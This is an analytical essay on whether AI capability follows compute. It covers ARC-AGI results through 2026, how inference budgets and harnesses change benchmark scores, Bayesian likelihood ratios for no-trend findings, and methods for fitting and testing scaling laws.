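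Some of o3's score may also have come from practice on ARC puzzles. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Practice on a test's format can raise scores substantially, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for other benchmarks. But practice alone did little for small models without reasoning training. In *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, fine-tuning on ARC puzzles raised Llama 3 from 5% to 9% and Mistral from 2% to 3%. A model that could already reason might have gained more from the same practice, so the share of o3's score that came from practice is unknown.

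A chart of scores against training compute leaves out all of this inference compute. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but if the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the 57 million tokens for each puzzle would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP. All 100 puzzles would take about 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. Even if the chart showed training and inference compute combined, the two budgets would be barely distinguishable, although the larger one raised the score by 12 points.

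### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The same sequence followed with harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more reasoning steps. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder reported scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, neither of which reasons at length, and 1–2% for o3.

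ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, the best verified result for a commercial model. Methods other than scaling also raised scores. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with a score of 24%, using a model with only four billion parameters. The team trained it on machine-made puzzles and used test-time training, which keeps updating the model's parameters while it works on the test. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, with Google's and Anthropic's best models close behind.

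ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Leading models scored below 1% that month. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, as reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, three companies had models above 97%.

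Part of this rise came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness kept only the notes a model chose to write down, so the model lost its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI kept that reasoning and had the model summarise long histories instead of cutting them off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to all customers are fair, but that harnesses built for the benchmark are not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

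In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows each run's score and total cost, to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, harness that keeps reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
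| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The harness can't explain the whole improvement, because the best OpenAI score under the standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. But the measured effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the harness. Moving from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard harness but less than one with the other, because scores there were already near the ceiling.

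Cost is a poor guide here too. The highest-scoring run with the standard harness was also the cheapest, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves. A plot of those scores against spending would show scores falling as spending rose.

### Whether the no-trend result was right

Chollet saw o3 as confirming his argument. In ARC Prize's report on the model, he wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In his view, progress had required a new method, and more pretraining would not have been enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models without reasoning at inference still did poorly even on the first set of puzzles. If that is correct, the no-trend result for pretraining still held 15 months after o3 had solved most of those puzzles.

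*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, a forum post, reports a score of 50% with a model that ARC Prize had measured at 9% on public puzzles. The pretrained model was the same, so the gain had to come from how it was used. This fits Chollet's view that the puzzles require a search for new programs, but it also qualifies his claim by suggesting that existing models could do much more than their scores implied.

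Defenders of compute-based forecasts reply that compute still drove the gains, but that it wasn't pretraining compute. ARC Prize's report on o3 says that performance on novel tasks improved with more compute, at least up to the level tested. Pretraining may have mattered as well. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only where the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field. Pretraining would then be necessary even if pretraining alone brought little improvement, as in the example with two models.

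Published evidence is not enough to determine how much each kind of compute contributed. That would require a developer to give models of several sizes the same reasoning training and test them all on ARC with the same inference budgets. *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the gain in OpenAI's newer model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together, without estimating how much each contributed.

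The no-trend result was a very poor guide to future ARC scores, though. At two points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 10% to 75.7% would have taken another 31 orders of magnitude of compute. Anyone who extended that line in mid-2024 would have been wrong within six months. Around that time, Chollet explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* why he thought language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence.

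The defenders' scaling laws did not predict the jump either. A forecaster could have correctly expected developers to find a better use for their compute, but could not have worked out from the pretraining curves when that would happen or how much it would add. If defenders count every later gain that used compute as a success for their forecasts, no result could count against them, so a forecast has to specify beforehand which kinds of compute it covers.

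High scores on ARC may also overstate progress in general reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers, deliberately or not, may have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can repeatedly generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This one example does not show how much such training raised scores. If models were trained this way, compute used for reinforcement learning did raise ARC scores, but part of the gain might not carry over to other tasks.

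The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain that way, because each private game is meant to be new to the player. ARC Prize had expected that models able to finish the games would still need more actions than people. GPT-6 Astra, with the harness that retains its reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

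### How much typical budgets understate scores

Inference budgets affect many benchmarks besides ARC. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with far more tokens than most testers allow. A model continued from a summary when its history grew too long. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was correct.

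The table compares the largest budget with a typical published one. Where published budgets differ, it uses the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases ranged from less than twofold to more than 600-fold.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
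| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Typical budgets therefore understated scores by about 12 points on two of the five benchmarks and by very little on the others. The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the largest budget there was only 1.4 times the typical one. Relative to the size of the budget increase, the gain was about the same as on FrontierMath, where the budget increased more.

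McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if the last doubling of its token budget added more than about 0.3 points. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. All ten models in a separate set of hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of five in a long simulated cyberattack at 100 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. Results on the other three benchmarks varied by model.

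On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the inference budget grew, while most of the newer ones kept improving. A test with a small budget might therefore show no trend across generations of models that differ widely at larger budgets. The study does not test whether training compute explains those differences, since it sorted models by release date.

The size of the gains is uncertain. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, because a user with an open question usually has no one to confirm the correct answer. Even that figure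 includes right answers that the model later abandoned.

How testers divide compute can matter more than how much they use. HealthBench scores barely rose as a single attempt grew longer. McFadyen and colleagues then compared success rates, counting an answer as a success if it scored above the median. When they split the same total compute among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The same change added only three points on FrontierMath. The flat HealthBench trend therefore doesn't extend to running more attempts, provided that someone can pick out the best answer.

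### What a scaling test has to record

Anyone running a scaling test needs to report how many tokens each model could use and how many it used, how many attempts it made, and how the testers chose which answer to score. They also need to report whether the model had tools, whether it found out when an answer was wrong, and what it could remember between steps. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that memory alone can change a score by tens of points. Cost is also worth reporting, but it can't replace these details, because prices change and a better harness can raise the score while lowering the cost.

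Testers should run every model at several inference budgets over the same wide range and publish the whole curve. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, those scores are only a lower limit on what the models can do. If the curves level off, and do so no higher for models with more pretraining compute, the no-trend result is much stronger evidence, because it no longer depends on the testers' choice of budget.

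The write-up of the test should also state what reasoning training the models had, and whether it included tasks like those in the test. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a flat trend holds for pretraining in general or only for models not yet trained to use what they learned from it.

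## How far a no-trend result should move a forecast

How much a no-trend result should change a forecast depends on how likely that result was if scores follow compute and how likely it was if they don't. If a test would probably have found no trend in either case, finding none is almost no evidence.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses:

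$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{no trend, if capability does not follow compute})}{P(\text{no trend, if it does})}$$

Statisticians often call this ratio a Bayes factor. Multiplying the odds of a hypothesis before the result by this factor gives the odds afterwards (*Computing Bayes factors to measure evidence from experiments*, 2018).

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that capability on some family of tasks follows compute. The table shows how a no-trend result changes that belief. The numbers are illustrative.

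| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no trend if capability follows compute | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of no trend if it does not | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 9.5 |
| Belief that capability follows compute, afterwards | 79% | 30% |

For the strong test, the probability of a no-trend result is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 with capability following compute and 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 with capability not following it. A no-trend result therefore lowers the belief that capability follows compute from 80% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.19), or about 30%.

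The weak test is much like the example with five models spanning one order of magnitude of compute, which would miss a steep trend about 89% of the time. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) treats a ratio near 1 as absence of evidence, and a ratio above 1 as evidence that the effect is absent. *Development and Realization of Validation Benchmarks* (2020) reproduces the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, on which a ratio of 3 to 10 is "substantial" and 10 to 100 is "strong". Even the strong test has a ratio just under 10, so a forecaster who began 95% sure would still be 67% sure after it.

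Even ten weak tests that all found no trend would lower the 80% only to about 70%, and only if their errors were independent. Ten benchmarks run on the same five models would lower it less.

The calculation depends on both the test's statistical power and the chance that something hides the trend from the test. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of detecting a trend in the scores, but there is a one-in-five chance that the scoring or a mix of training recipes hides the trend completely. If capability does follow compute, the probability of finding no trend is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, rather than 0.1. The forecaster's confidence that capability follows compute therefore ends at 54% instead of 30%.

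### What a flat result does to each forecast

A benchmark result with no trend should not change a forecast of loss. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the small Delphi models, these models scored near zero on GSM8K, yet the team used their losses to predict the final loss of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 0.2%, with 300 times less compute than training that model took.

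A sound no-trend result should move a forecast of the same benchmark most. Suppose the forecaster expected a 20-point gain from a hundredfold increase in compute, and the twenty-model test then put the slope between −2.5 and 3.5 points per tenfold increase. Within the range tested, the forecast should fall to between a 5-point loss and a 7-point gain. For larger models, the forecaster should allow for a late jump, particularly if the scores were near the floor.

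How far a no-trend result should move a forecast of general capability depends on how representative the task is. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that general capability follows compute and can run the strong test on either a representative task or an unusual one. Scores on the representative task usually follow compute if general capability does, and usually don't otherwise. Scores on the unusual task depend mostly on something else.

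| | Representative task | Unusual task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that task scores follow compute if general capability does | 95% | 82% |
| Chance that they do if general capability does not | 20% | 72% |
| Belief about general capability after no trend | 42% | 75% |
| Belief about general capability after a clear trend | 94% | 82% |

These numbers, also illustrative, give both tasks the same 80% starting chance of following compute. A no-trend result therefore cuts that chance to 30% for either task, but it lowers the belief about general capability by 38 percentage points for one task and by 5 for the other. In a forecast like Cotra's, such a result weakens the assumption that enough compute will produce the capability, but doesn't change her estimate of the brain's computation.

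In the last row of the table, a clear trend on the unusual task raises the belief about general capability by only two points, so one clean curve also gives defenders of compute-based forecasts little support. An average over many tasks is better evidence, though it can hide exceptions.

When all the models tested score near zero, a flat result is especially weak evidence that larger models will fail, because small models would probably score that low whether or not larger ones will succeed. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) makes the related argument that extrapolation often works well for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent, but is a poor guide to tasks it cannot do at all. Erdil points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming,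 mathematics or answering questions, which were among the most prominent uses of AI by 2025.

For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources a human brain uses. About 10²⁴ FLOP of training should suffice with a good enough algorithm. Developers had already passed that level but lacked the algorithm. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between what developers had used so far and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, this assumption gives about a 20% chance of success, or 10% after halving it for uncertainty about the model. Erdil thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

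This is a good reason not to treat today's failures as permanent. But the 10% estimate depends heavily on the assumed range and uses no benchmark scores, so benchmark results can't change it, whether they show no trend or a steep one.

A flat result has little direct effect on a forecast extrapolated from release dates, because the trend over time includes progress from better methods as well as from compute. It could still change what the forecaster expects to happen if compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates imply that compute accounts for roughly half to 70% of the growth in time horizons. If a sound test on similar agent tasks found no effect of training compute, better methods would have to explain more of that growth. Slower growth in training compute would then matter less, unless it also meant less compute for the experiments that produce better methods.

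### Whether any result could count against the forecasts

Critics say that defenders can explain away any no-trend result by blaming the sample, the score, the models, the task or the kind of compute. Marcus, for example, objects in *A new AI scaling law shell game* that scaling laws were supposed to predict performance from data, parameters and compute, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was now talking about "a new scaling law" for inference compute.

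The charge is partly fair. Inference compute did raise scores, dramatically on ARC-AGI, but people announced the scaling law only after seeing those gains, so it did not predict them.

Defenders of a compute-based forecast can't dismiss a test for finding no trend and still cite it if it finds one. Suppose they hold that the test would find no trend 95% of the time even if capability follows compute. It would then find a trend 5% of the time, which is also how often it would find one by chance if capability did not follow compute. The likelihood ratio is therefore one for both results, so a trend on that test could not support the forecast either.

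An explanation for a missing trend should also be testable. If the answer format hid the trend, it should appear in another format, and if unequal preparation hid it, it should appear once all the models have had the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the second test, and the trend appeared. If the trend doesn't appear in such a test, defenders of the forecast should give up the explanation.

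The better protection is to agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their hypotheses, experimental designs and analyses in advance, and that they use several kinds of score. The rule should be numerical, since *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* found that labels for the same plots changed with the instructions. Defenders could reasonably accept that these results would count against them:

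- **Loss:** a larger model's loss is above the range the forecast gave, and better tuning does not fix it.
- **One benchmark:** in each of several model families, the whole confidence interval for the slope is below the smallest gain the forecast needs.
- **General capability:** scores are flat on most of a varied set of tasks that both sides chose before the test, at every inference budget.
- **Trends over time:** time horizons stop lengthening for 18 months while compute keeps growing at its usual pace. At one doubling every seven months, they should have grown almost sixfold.

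Critics need to make a similar commitment. If they claim that nobody can forecast performance on a certain task, an accurate forecast, registered in advance and repeated on several models, should count against that claim.

Some researchers already make forecasts that can be publicly proven wrong. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming score by extrapolating from models with a thousandth of the compute. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) forecast the loss of a 535-billion-parameter model. They based the forecast on records from four smaller runs and the large run's first measurements, and froze it on 25 August, when training was about 4% complete. Over the next 14 checkpoints, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the official scaling law, and all 14 losses fell within their 90% interval.

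Li and Liu had an advantage in this comparison because the official law used only the smaller runs. With only those runs, their method's error was 0.079, worse than the official law's. Their success is therefore evidence that forecasts can improve once a run has started, which doesn't help someone predict a model whose training hasn't begun. The scored checkpoints also covered only the first 15% of training.

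### Which runs and formulas extrapolate well

To predict how larger models will perform, a forecaster has to choose which smaller models to train and which formula to fit. *ScAn-Bench* compares ways of making both choices. It draws on more than 1,000 training runs of language models with 16 million to one billion parameters. A statistical stand-in built from those runs estimates the loss of other training configurations, so researchers can simulate 100 evaluations in 17 seconds instead of using about 3,500 hours of GPU time. *ScAn-Bench* also includes a stand-in for models that match images with text.

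The researchers tried four ways of choosing runs: two grids adapted from the Chinchilla work, random search, and CARBS, a method that uses earlier results to pick promising configurations. They then predicted loss at 20 times the largest compute in the sample, using either a simple power law like Kaplan's or the Chinchilla formula.

No combination of formula and sampling method was best for both kinds of model. The Chinchilla formula generally predicted loss better, but the simple power law was more accurate for language models when CARBS chose the runs. A power law fitted to runs from a grid predicted the best model size well. CARBS did badly at this because it concentrated on promising configurations and covered too narrow a range. A sampling method that is good at finding a strong model can be poor for forecasting.

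These findings are about loss, not benchmark scores, and the largest language-model runs used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The stand-in is also imprecise, with a typical error of 0.27 on language models. That is nearly as much as the 0.33 by which a tenfold increase in compute would lower a loss of 3 under Kaplan's law.

The choice of runs also mattered in other studies. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) found that two fits with the same number of runs could differ greatly in accuracy. In *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues select each new run by how much they expect it to reduce uncertainty about the large models they want to predict, relative to the compute it needs. This favours runs that can distinguish between curves that fit the existing data but diverge at larger scale. Across eight kinds of scaling problem, their method often came close to the accuracy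 of fitting every run, with about 10% of the compute.

One common plan has a hidden weakness. Many researchers train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. If the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula are also equal, its two terms merge:

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(kN)^{\alpha}} = \frac{A + B\,k^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The runs then determine only the combined numerator, so many pairs of A and B fit equally well but give different predictions for a model trained at another ratio. Varying the ratio across runs remedies this. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fit is unstable even when the exponents are only nearly equal, as they usually are.

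The formula matters most when conditions change, for example when developers run short of new text and repeat what they have. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose this one:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, E is the loss floor, and h is larger when a model is too small, trains too briefly or has too little distinct data for its size. This formula had the lowest error of those compared in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs with more compute or more data. Bryant and Liu stress that each fit applies only to one family of architectures, one data distribution and one training recipe.

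### A more informative test

If the test had only a 2% chance of missing a real trend, and the other numbers stayed the same, a no-trend result would lower an 80% belief to 8% instead of 30%.

Such a test would need several model families, each with a single training recipe, so that one unusual recipe could not determine the result. The models in each family should span about four orders of magnitude of compute. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be much more informative than many similar ones. Most of the tuning can be done on small models, where it matters most and takes little compute. By their figures, training a model with a billion parameters once takes as much compute as training one with 34 million parameters 1,024 times.

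The largest models should be left out of the fit and used to test it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same scaling law to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated, because the estimates of the floor varied so much. Checking the fit against the held-out models would show whether this had happened. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* adds that larger models are usually more useful than small ones for fitting a law, so a test should not rely on tiny models alone.

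The tasks should be varied, and even the smallest models should score clearly above chance on them. Where that isn't possible, testers could give hints or measure the probability of a correct solution, but they should also report the ordinary score. Every model should be tested at the same set of inference budgets.

Before testing the held-out models, both sides would write down the smallest gain that matters, the predicted scores and the largest error they would accept. They should allow for some error. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports that random variation between training runs keeps the best achievable error at about 4%, and that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still help with decisions.

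Outsiders could run much of this test on open models, though they would need more model families like Delphi. Only developers could run it at the frontier, because nobody else can train a matched series of models at that scale.
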